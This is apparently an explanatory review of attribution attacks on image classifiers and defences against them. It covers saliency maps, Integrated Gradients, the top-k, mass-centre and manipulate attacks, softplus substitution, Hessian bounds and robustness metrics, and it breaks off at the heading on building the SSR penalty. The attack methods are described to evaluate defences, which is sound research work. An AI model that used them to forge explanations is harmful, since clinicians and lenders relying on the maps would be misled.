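# Smoothing gradients to protect image attribution maps from attack: training penalties and averaging at inference

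## What is an attribution attack, and why do gradient maps give way to it?

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a class, such as "sunflower" or "trailer truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and the class alone doesn't show which part of the picture led to it. An attribution map helps explain the result by scoring each pixel by how much it mattered to the output. Software usually shows the scores as a heatmap beside the image. In medical imaging, for instance, an analyst can use the map to check whether a model that flags a tumour relied on the tissue or on something else in the scan.

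A map of this kind is hard to trust if two nearly identical images yield very different maps. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a change too small to see can move the heatmap to another part of the image while the predicted class stays the same. A deliberate change of this sort is an attribution attack. Researchers have developed two families of defence. One adds a penalty during training so that the model's gradients change slowly as the image changes. The other averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, without changing the trained model. Both are based on the same explanation of why gradient-based maps are fragile.

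### Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

A classifier first computes one number per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Write $x$ for the image, a list of $d$ pixel values (150,528 of them for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), and $f(x)$ for the logit of the predicted class. The saliency map is the gradient of that logit with respect to the image:

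$$S(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$$

The gradient's $i$-th entry is the rate at which the logit changes with the $i$-th pixel value. Papers turn this gradient into a map in different ways. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou take absolute values and divide by their sum, so that the scores for each image add up to one. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the map as the signed gradient and allows $f$ to be either the logit or the softmax probability.

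A gradient describes the model only very close to one image, so it can mislead even without an attacker. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the curve is nearly flat by $x = 1$, with a slope of only 0.034. The saliency map therefore gives the feature a score close to zero.

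Integrated Gradients is a remedy for this. The user picks a baseline image $x'$, often an all-black one, and collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$IG(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the example above, the integral recovers the full 0.993, and in general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen points on the line, so the map requires a few dozen gradient computations instead of the one needed for a saliency map.

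### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's task as follows. Let $I(x)$ be the attribution map and $D$ a measure of how different two maps are. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

with the further condition that $x$ and $x + \delta$ receive the same predicted class. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255 a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift every value by about 3 per cent of the range. Other work measures the budget as a Euclidean length, and the conversion is worth knowing, because most of the attacks use the per-pixel limit while most of the theory uses the Euclidean one. An attacker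 who shifts all 150,528 values by 8/255 has moved the image a Euclidean distance of about 12, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation that looks tiny pixel by pixel can be a long step in the space of images.

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image, moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises $D$, and clips the result to stay within the budget. Ghorbani and colleagues take 300 such steps. The attacker then keeps the intermediate image with the largest $D$ among those that still receive the original class. The objective itself does not preserve the prediction, so the attacker relies on many of the intermediate images keeping it.

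Three choices of $D$ give three attacks. In the top-k attack, the attacker notes which $k$ pixels scored highest on the original image and minimises their total score, wherever the importance may go instead. The mass-centre attack treats the map as a distribution of weight over the image, with its centre at

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{ij}\,(i,j)$$

and pushes that centre as far as possible from its starting place, on the reasoning that a viewer's attention tends to follow it. For the targeted attack, the attacker marks out a region of the image and maximises the total score inside it. In one example the network classifies a photograph as a trailer truck before and after the attack, and with a budget of 8 the saliency moves from the truck to a cloud above it.

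Ghorbani and colleagues tested the first two attacks on SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, using 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Every image kept its class and the model's confidence barely changed, but both attacks disrupted the maps far more than random noise of the same size. Even random noise changed which pixels scored highest. When the team randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This was partly because rankings of single pixels are unstable, since the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged. The designed attacks changed the overall shape too, and the mass-centre attack changed it most. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three tested methods to attack (the third was DeepLIFT, which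 compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image). Maps for the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10 held up better than maps for the much larger ImageNet photographs.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and let the attacker choose the entire map. Their method is now known as the manipulate attack. The attacker fixes a target map $h^t$, for instance the map that belongs to a photograph of a cat, and searches for a slightly altered photograph of a dog that produces it. The search minimises a loss with two terms:

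$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the attribution map, $g$ is the vector of all class probabilities and $x_{adv}$ is the altered image. The first term draws the map towards the target, the second holds the outputs near their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. This is stricter than requiring the predicted class to stay the same, because it also holds the probabilities of the other classes near their original values, so someone monitoring the model's confidence would find nothing odd. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, but Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original and altered images afterwards and found them very similar. Wang and colleagues later ran the same attack under explicit per-pixel budgets of 2 to 16.

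The main experiment used VGG-16, a large convolutional network, and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, including the saliency map and Integrated Gradients. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, the median change in the output vector was about one part in a thousand, and the maps closely resembled their targets. One target was a picture of a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation. The attack worked comparably well on three other network designs. This is more damaging than a scrambled ranking because an attacker who controls the whole map can make it plausible, while a scrambled map may look suspicious to someone who knows the subject.

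### Why attackers swap ReLU for softplus

Both teams met the same obstacle when they tried to improve the perturbation step by step. Each step requires the derivative of the map with respect to the image, which is a second derivative of the network because the map is already a first derivative. Convolutional networks like these mostly use the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. Its second derivative is zero on both lines and does not exist where they meet. For a saliency map, the attacker's objective is therefore flat almost everywhere, and its gradient does not show how to change the image.

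The way round this is to work on a copy of the network with the same weights and a rounded activation function, softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the bend. The second derivative of softplus peaks at $\beta/4$ when $z = 0$ and falls to nearly zero within a few multiples of $1/\beta$. The copy therefore has a non-zero second derivative at images near a corner, which the attacker can use to locate the corner. After the search, the attacker feeds the altered image to the original ReLU network, which also produces the changed map. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results when they raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search. A plausible reason is that a wide bend helps the attacker locate corners from further away at the start, while a sharp one makes the copy match the original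 network more closely at the end.

So the zero second derivative of a ReLU network offers no protection. It blocks the most direct way of computing the attack and leaves the vulnerability where it was. (The same substitution, with a small $\beta$ and on the defender's side, is also a way to make maps steadier.)

### What the attacker needs, and who is misled

The attacker in these papers can alter the image before the classifier receives it, has a full copy of the network, including its weights, and knows which attribution method the user will apply. The attacker may not need to know the exact method, however. Wang and colleagues optimised perturbations against the saliency map alone, on 200 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, and found that the same perturbations also shifted the Integrated Gradients maps considerably. The attacker does not change the model. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations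 via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lists model manipulation, backdoors and poisoned training data as other ways to produce a false map, all of which require a different kind of access.

New attacks on the same maps continue to appear. *eXIAA* (2025) describes one that uses images from the runner-up class, the one the model ranks second, and tests it on saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and a DeepLIFT variant. The model's confidence in the original class changed by less than 5 per cent on average, except at high attack strengths, where it could change by more than 10 per cent.

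An attribution attack misleads whoever reads the map. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician whose model correctly labels a pathology image as malignant. If the clinician uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, an altered image could send the needle to the wrong place, and the correct label would give no warning. They also mention lenders and borrowers who want to know why a model considers someone a credit risk. Both cases are hypothetical, and the experiments used public benchmarks. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that measurement biases could also perturb an image without an attacker, and their random-noise result suggests that ordinary sensor noise may be enough to reorder the top pixels.

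The saliency map accurately shows the gradient at both the original image and the altered one. The problem is that the network's gradient differs so much between two images that look the same. A defence therefore has to change the network or change what the map measures.

### Kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and within each region every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network reduces to $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for some fixed $w$ and $b$. Every image in the region has the same saliency map, $w$. At the boundary between two regions, a ReLU switches on or off, so $f$ has a kink and $w$ jumps to a new value.

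An attacker can completely change a saliency map with a tiny change to the image, even when the network has only two input pixels and one ReLU. The network $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs the larger of the two pixel values. At the image (0.501, 0.500), the saliency map is (1, 0), which puts all the importance on the first pixel. Moving the image a distance of 0.0014, to (0.500, 0.501), rotates the map by 90 degrees to (0, 1) and shifts all the importance to the second pixel, while the output stays at 0.501.

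Integrated Gradients fails on the same example. With a black baseline, the map goes from (0.501, 0) to (0, 0.501), because the straight line from black to the image runs close beside the kink for its whole length, on one side in the first case and on the other in the second. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two neighbouring points on either side of a ridge. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as continuous in the input, which is true when the function's gradient is continuous, but this function's gradient is not. The example depends on an unlucky arrangement. If a kink crosses the path at an angle, a small shift in the image moves the crossing point only slightly, so the integral also changes only slightly. That probably explains much of the extra resistance Ghorbani and colleagues observed.

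Dombrowski and colleagues describe the geometry in terms of surfaces of constant output. An attacker who wants to keep the output fixed has to travel along such a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. The map turns as the surface bends. In the two-pixel example the "surface" is an L-shaped line and the attacker steps round its corner. For a network with softplus units, they prove that the change in the map, once they have scaled the gradient to unit length, obeys

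$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{max}$ measures the tightest bend in the surface near the image, $d_g$ is the distance between the two images along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The bound has two weak spots. The distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike may be far apart in the sense that counts. And as $\beta$ grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the right-hand side grows without limit, which matches the infinitely tight bend at a kink.

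### What a Lipschitz constant can promise

The stability of a saliency map can be measured with a Lipschitz constant. A function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in a region if $\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for all pairs of points there, so $L$ caps the ratio of change in output to change in input. The model's output $f$ and its gradient $\nabla f$ have separate constants, and only the gradient's constant directly measures how steady a saliency map is. Wang and colleagues call this constant $\lambda$ and use it to define attribution robustness.

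Their Theorem 1 claims a link between the two. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in a ball around $x$, the theorem puts $\lambda$ at no more than a constant multiple of $L$. The proof is short. No gradient in the ball is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. Dividing by the distance between the two points gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{2L}{\|x - x^*\|}$$

where $x^*$ is the point in the ball at which the ratio is worst. Wang and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ is proportional to $L$.

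That conclusion wrongly treats the distance in the denominator as a constant. In the two-pixel network, $L$ equals 1. The gradient jumps by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0014, a ratio of 1,000, and the formula's upper bound is 1,414. If the two images are ten times closer to the kink, both the ratio and the bound rise tenfold. The gradient therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant across a kink. The lemma behind the proof assumes a continuously differentiable function, which a ReLU network is not.

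The claim can fail even when the function is smooth. The function $\sin(kx)/k$ is infinitely differentiable and has Lipschitz constant 1 for every $k$, but its gradient, $\cos(kx)$, changes at a rate of up to $k$. A model can therefore have a modest $L$ and a gradient that changes arbitrarily fast.

The proof does show that no attack within the ball can change the saliency map by more than $2L$. For the saliency map of a fixed network with a finite $L$, this contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who write in their summary of the attack literature, without a self-contained proof, that the change can be made arbitrarily large. But we can learn little from this bound about how much the heatmap a user sees can change. Dividing every logit by ten also divides $L$ by ten, yet the saliency map looks exactly the same once the software has rescaled the scores for display. In the two-pixel network, a jump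 well below the bound was enough to move all the importance from one pixel to the other.

### Curvature and the input Hessian

To limit the rate of change one has to go to second derivatives. The input Hessian $H$ is the $d \times d$ matrix with entries $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, and a symmetric matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For a Euclidean budget $r$ this gives Theorem 3 of Wang and colleagues:

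$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\lesssim\; r \cdot \max_i |\xi_i|$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$ at $x$. The change in the map is at most the budget times the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the usual one-number summary of curvature. It is the quantity that training penalties try to shrink.

The sign is $\lesssim$ because the proof uses a first-order Taylor approximation. An exact version needs the largest eigenvalue anywhere between the two images, and the value at the starting image may be a poor estimate of the values elsewhere in a ball of radius 12. In the extreme case of ReLU logits, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the formula predicts that the map cannot change, but the two-pixel network's map changes completely.

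Replacing ReLU with softplus partly fixes the formula. The largest eigenvalue in the two-pixel network is then $\beta/2$, reached where ReLU had its kink. For the same pair of images, the exact version of the bound compares with the true change as follows.

| Activation | Largest eigenvalue between the images | Budget times eigenvalue | Actual change in the saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| softplus, β = 10 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
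| softplus, β = 100 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| softplus, β = 1,000 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| softplus, β = 10,000 | 5,000 | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| ReLU | undefined at the kink | none | 1.41 |

The eigenvalue predicts the change almost perfectly when the bend is wide compared with the attacker's step. When the bend is much narrower than the step, the curvature bound is useless because it is looser than the ceiling of $2L$, which is 2 here. Whether a curvature bound is informative therefore depends on the size of the step as well as on the model.

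Differentiating the training loss or the log-probability instead of the logit can also give a non-zero Hessian for a ReLU network, because softmax is curved even inside a region where the network is linear. But this curvature comes from softmax and still omits the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU kinks.

The Hessian also helps to explain why a designed perturbation does so much more than noise. If a single eigenvalue dominates, a step along its eigenvector has the full effect, while a random step of the same length typically has a fraction $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it, or about 1/388 for a 224-by-224 colour image. Ghorbani and colleagues make a related argument with the one-layer model $S = g(w \cdot x)$. They show that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ per pixel, with signs matched to $w$, changes each importance score by a relative amount that grows with the number of pixels, which they give as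 a reason why large images are more fragile. The CIFAR-10 comparison is consistent with this. In their model, however, every score changes by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking and the normalised map, which their attacks target, does not change. To move importance from one pixel to another, a network needs at least two competing directions, as in the two-pixel example. The strong effect of plain noise on the top 1,000 pixels also suggests that trained networks have many sensitive directions, or that one noisy step crosses many kinks at once.

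Many current image models have no kinks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, also tie the fragility of gradient-based maps to the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, in their case that of the log-probability. They note that vision transformers, a widely used family of image models, already use a smooth activation function named GELU, and that the benefit of smoothing it further is unclear. In these models the Hessian exists everywhere, so the gradient changes at a finite rate around any given image, and an attacker can differentiate the map without a substitute network. That rate can still be very large, since GELU alone does not keep it small.

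## How is a defence tested?

Researchers test a defence by attacking it, because the curvature at an image only partly indicates how far an attacker can move the map. They compute the attribution map for an image, run an attack within a fixed budget, compute the map again and measure how much the two maps differ, then average this difference over many images. Wang and colleagues used 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a collection of flower photographs, and 1,000 from ImageNet, with 50 attack steps per image. The result depends on the measure of difference and the strength of the attack, and researchers disagree about both.

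### Four ways to compare two maps

Let $z$ be the original map and $z'$ the map after the attack, each with $d$ scores.

Top-k intersection compares the highest-scoring pixels. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the sets of top $k$ pixels before and after the attack, the usual version is the share of pixels that stay in the top $k$, $|S_k \cap T_k|/k$. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it this way. Wang and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, the share of the new map's total weight that falls on the old top pixels:

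$$\sum_{i \in S_k} \frac{|z'_i|}{\sum_j |z'_j|}$$

Spearman rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels. With $r_i$ and $r'_i$ as the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Some papers use Kendall's rank correlation instead, which is based on how many pairs of pixels keep their order.

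Mass-centre displacement is the distance between the mass centres of the two maps. For a single row of pixels whose scores add up to one, it is $|\sum_i i\,(z_i - z'_i)|$.

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the maps:

$$1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|_2\,\|z'\|_2}$$

It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.

A row of six pixels might have scores 0.05, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. One attack could shift every score one pixel to the right, with the last score wrapping round to the first pixel. Another could swap the highest and lowest scores, which would move the peak from the second pixel to the sixth.

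| Measure | No change | Shift by one pixel | Peak moved to the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection, by count | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 intersection, by weight | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1 | 0.31 | −0.43 |
| Mass-centre displacement | 0 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Counting top pixels gives the two attacks the same score, although most viewers would find the second far more misleading. Scoring by weight has another drawback, because it gives an unchanged map 0.70 instead of 1. The 0.70 is the share of weight that the top two pixels held before the attack, so a map concentrated on a few pixels gets a high score whether or not it resists attack.

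### One score for four budgets

Wang and colleagues ran each attack with per-pixel budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. To get a single number, they plotted each measure against $\log_2$ of the budget and took the area under the curve. The logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the interval has width 3, and dividing a score by 3 gives a rough average over the budgets. If straight lines join the four points, the score for a measure $m$ is

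$$\tfrac{1}{2} m(2) + m(4) + m(8) + \tfrac{1}{2} m(16)$$

For the saliency map on ImageNet under the top-k attack, the area for cosine distance was 0.93. Dividing by 3 gives an average distance of 0.31, or an angle of about 46 degrees. The area for Spearman correlation was 1.73, an average correlation of 0.58. Higher scores are better for top-k intersection and Spearman correlation, and lower scores are better for cosine distance and mass-centre displacement. Mass-centre displacement grows with image size, so its scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are not comparable. Wang and colleagues added cosine distance to the measures they took from Ghorbani and colleagues partly because its range does not depend on image size.

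The area under the curve doesn't show the curve's shape. A defence that works well at a perturbation budget of 2 but fails at 16 can get the same score as one that is mediocre at every budget, and a user who expects only tiny perturbations would want to know which of the two they had.

The four measures can also rank methods differently, so reporting only one can change which method appears best. On the flower photographs, Wang and colleagues tested two averaged maps alongside the saliency map and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over copies of the image with Gaussian noise, and Uniform Gradient does the same with uniform noise. Under the top-k attack, Uniform Gradient had the best top-k score, Integrated Gradients had the best rank correlation, and SmoothGrad was best on the other two measures. One of those two was mass-centre displacement, on which Uniform Gradient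 was worst.

Uniform Gradient's top-k score on CIFAR-10 probably reflects how concentrated the map was more than how well it resisted the attack. The score was 2.94 out of 3, but the Spearman area was only 1.85. By the weight formula, 20 pixels must have held about 98 per cent of the map's weight after the attack. The score also stayed between 2.94 and 2.98 for every training method in the comparison.

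### The worst-case angle

An attack designed to displace the top pixels doesn't necessarily produce the largest possible cosine distance, so a good cosine score under a top-k attack is weak evidence. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the mismatch by having the attacker maximise the same quantity that they report:

$$\mathcal{R} = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left\| \frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|_2} - \frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|_2} \right\|_2 - \gamma\, \|l(x) - l(x+\delta)\|_2$$

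Here $e$ is the attribution map, $l$ is the vector of log-probabilities for all classes, and $\gamma$ sets how much a change in the output counts against the attacker. The first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two maps. It is 0 when the maps point in the same direction, 1.41 when they are at a right angle and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the six-pixel row, the shift gives 0.76. An undefended ResNet-50 averaged 0.61, an angle of about 36 degrees, or more if the attack also changed the output.

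Dividing each map by its length removes changes in overall scale, which a user would not see in the displayed map. The remaining changes, in the map's direction, are closer to changes in what the map appears to mean.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also compute the map from the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its logit. Because softmax gives the log-probability a non-zero second derivative even in a ReLU network, the attacker can differentiate the map without a softplus copy. They argue that this makes tests simpler, easier to reproduce and closer to real use.

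It may also make the attack weaker. Within a linear region, the log-probability gradient of a two-class network always points along the difference between the two logit gradients, so only its length can change. The first term of $\mathcal{R}$ is then flat, and the attacker needs the softplus swap again. With more classes, the direction can change as the probabilities of the other classes shift, but this still gives the attacker no information about a kink further ahead. For a ReLU network, a low $\mathcal{R}$ could therefore mean that the map is steady or that the search missed the kinks. An attack using the softplus copy would help distinguish the two.

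### Random noise, transferred attacks and adaptive attacks

The cheapest test adds random noise to the image. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

where $\Phi$ is the attribution map. The formula doesn't divide by the distance between the images, so the result stays finite at a kink, where the gradient's Lipschitz constant does not. In practice, Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum by drawing random points and keeping the worst. The method is still in use. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, draws ten random perturbations per image, scales the maps to unit length and divides the change by the length of the perturbation. It includes the warning that a sample of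 this kind is not a worst-case bound.

The strongest perturbation found by random sampling can be far weaker than the worst case. If a single eigenvalue dominates the input Hessian of a 224-by-224 colour image, the best of ten random steps would typically have about half a per cent of the effect of a designed step of the same length. A million random steps would raise that only to about 1.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues also object that random sampling may easily miss an adversarial image in a space as large as ImageNet's. A noise test is useful for checking how camera noise affects a map, but it cannot show the effect of an attack.

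A tester can also transfer an attack, by computing a perturbation against the plain saliency map and then checking whether it changes the defended map too. This takes much less computation than attacking an averaged map directly. Wang and colleagues average over 50 noisy copies, so each step of a direct attack takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a step against the saliency map. A transferred attack realistically models an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Even if it fails, the defended map may still be vulnerable to perturbations computed against it directly.

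In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the defended map. Against SmoothGrad, the attacker differentiates the whole average, using enough noise samples at each step to estimate which way the average will move. Against a training penalty, the attacker uses the retrained network's weights and chooses a method that the penalty hasn't disabled. A penalty might flatten the curvature that an attack follows but leave the kinks in place, and a copy of the network with softplus activations could still help the attacker find them.

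Only an adaptive attack tests a defence fully, because a defence has to withstand the best perturbation available and the other two tests search for a different one. Even an adaptive attack gives only a lower bound on how far a map can be moved. If it fails, the defence may be strong or the search may be poor, and distinguishing the two requires trying more steps, new starting points and other objectives. Wang and colleagues used 50 steps, compared with 300 in the original attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did attack the averaged maps directly, but on ImageNet these attacks changed the maps hardly any more than a perturbation transferred from the saliency map did. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different numbers of images and partly different objectives. Still, an attack aimed at the defended map should change it more than a transferred one,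 and when it doesn't, a stronger attack is worth trying.

### Does a shift of a few pixels matter?

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that part of the apparent fragility of attribution maps comes from the measures used. Top-k intersection, Spearman and Kendall compare maps pixel by pixel, so a highlight that moves one or two pixels within the same petal counts as a loss. The paper found that random noise could look as strong as a designed attack by these measures. If so, a test that relies on them can't show whether a defence stops attackers or only steadies the pixel ranking under noise.

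Their alternative, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), counts near misses as matches. One version is the share of new top pixels that lie within $w$ pixels of an old one, horizontally and vertically. Another reverses the roles, giving the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. In the six-pixel row with $w = 1$, the first version scores 1 for the shift and 0.5 for the distant move, whereas top-2 intersection scores them the same. The reversed version scores 1 for both, because the second pixel, which dropped out of the top two, is next to the third, which stayed in. Anyone using LENS should therefore report both versions.

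The choice of measure makes a large difference to the results. In one attacked flower photograph, only 14 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the two LENS scores with $w = 2$ were 0.40 and 0.62. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and random noise, the saliency map's average top-k intersection was 0.38 and its LENS score with $w = 3$ was 0.79. The gap between training methods was also smaller under LENS. A network trained on perturbed images so that its predictions resist attack scored only 0.17 on top-k intersection but 0.72 on LENS.

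Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a perturbation, and reported that 70 per cent of responses agreed with LENS and 30 per cent with top-k. This support for LENS is weaker than it sounds, because the 70 per cent includes responses from people who found the maps different but both relatable to the image, and from people who preferred the perturbed map. Neither response shows that the person thought the change was harmless.

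A wider window also makes it easier to score well by chance. Two unrelated maps of 224 by 224 pixels would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. With $w = 3$, each top pixel has a 49-pixel window around it, and 1,000 scattered windows could cover nearly the whole image. Real maps are clustered, which limits the effect, but Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that are spread out. If the spacing rule uses the same $w$, the windows must cover at least about a third of the image. With this spreading, the LENS score of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network, rose from 0.25 to 0.75 under the same noise. Some of that rise may come from coverage alone. Reporting the score for two unrelated maps would make these results easier to judge.

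When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the top-k attack to minimise a LENS score directly, they expected a stronger attack but got a weaker one, even as measured by LENS. So a good LENS score under the older attacks doesn't show that a map is safe from displacements of more than a few pixels, because researchers may not have found a good way to search for them yet.

### Is the map at fault, or the network?

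Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to how the images for comparison are chosen. Two images may look alike while the network gives them quite different outputs, and in that case a faithful map should change. A test that checks only the predicted class would count that change as a fault in the map, even though it reflects the network's behaviour. When Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85 per cent.

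They therefore require similar images to have similar logits as well. Image $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ if it lies within a distance $\rho$ of $x$ and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the map at $x$ and the maps at similar images:

$$OSR(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\, \|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|_2$$

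Lower values are better. The similar images come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network classifies images as real or generated. Each test image gets its own GAN, trained on about 1,500 copies of that image with extra loss terms for the logit and the predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

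Kiourti and colleagues trained one accurate network and one poor one on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an image's map with those of nearby training images, ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10 it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poor one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it measures the method and not the network.

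A simpler possible explanation is that OSR does not normalise the maps, so a method that produces small scores gets a small distance whether the network is good or bad. Dividing every score by ten would make any method look ten times more robust. The condition on the output is also loose. The experiments used $\delta = 5$, and a fall of 5 in one logit, with the others fixed, cuts that class's odds by a factor of about 150. The loss as printed even pushes in the wrong direction, since it falls to zero only once the logit has dropped by $\delta$ or more.

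The underlying objection is sound, and some attacks already address it. The manipulate attack keeps all the class probabilities near their original values, and $\mathcal{R}$ subtracts a penalty for any change in the log-probabilities. The top-k attack does neither, so its results should be reported with the change in output. But OSR can't replace an attack, because it averages over generated images rather than searching for the worst one. It is also a poor fit for training penalties, because they work by changing the network, and a score designed to ignore differences between networks would miss the intended effect.

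### Why robustness needs accuracy beside it

A network's maps can be perfectly steady because the network no longer works as a classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and then replaced its ReLU units with softplus, a smoother function. The original network had a sensitivity of $\mathcal{R} = 0.61$ and an accuracy of 77 per cent. After the replacement, $\mathcal{R}$ fell to 0.00, the best possible score, but accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. This is probably because a very rounded softplus is almost a straight line, which makes the whole network nearly linear, so its gradient points the same way for every image.

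A defence can score well on robustness even when the network classifies poorly, which is easy to miss if only robustness is reported. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, a penalty on changes in Integrated Gradients cut the saliency map's cosine area from 0.70 to 0.12 under the top-k attack, by far the best result of the training methods compared. But that network's training accuracy was only 49.5 per cent, against 81 to 83 per cent for the other two defended networks.

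Averaging at inference leaves the model and its predictions unchanged, so checking accuracy is not enough. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every image explains nothing, yet has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Averaging can move maps towards this extreme, so a test needs to measure faithfulness as well as robustness.

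## How does a training penalty make gradients smoother?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. A training penalty is an extra term in the loss. If the penalty grows with curvature, training has to balance fitting the labels against keeping the gradient steady.

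Penalising the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian directly has two problems. The Hessian has more than nine million entries even for a 32-by-32 colour image, and for the logits of a ReLU network it is zero wherever it exists, so training has nothing to reduce. Wang and colleagues propose a penalty called Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which avoids both problems by using the curvature of the loss instead of the logits.

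### Building the SSR penalty

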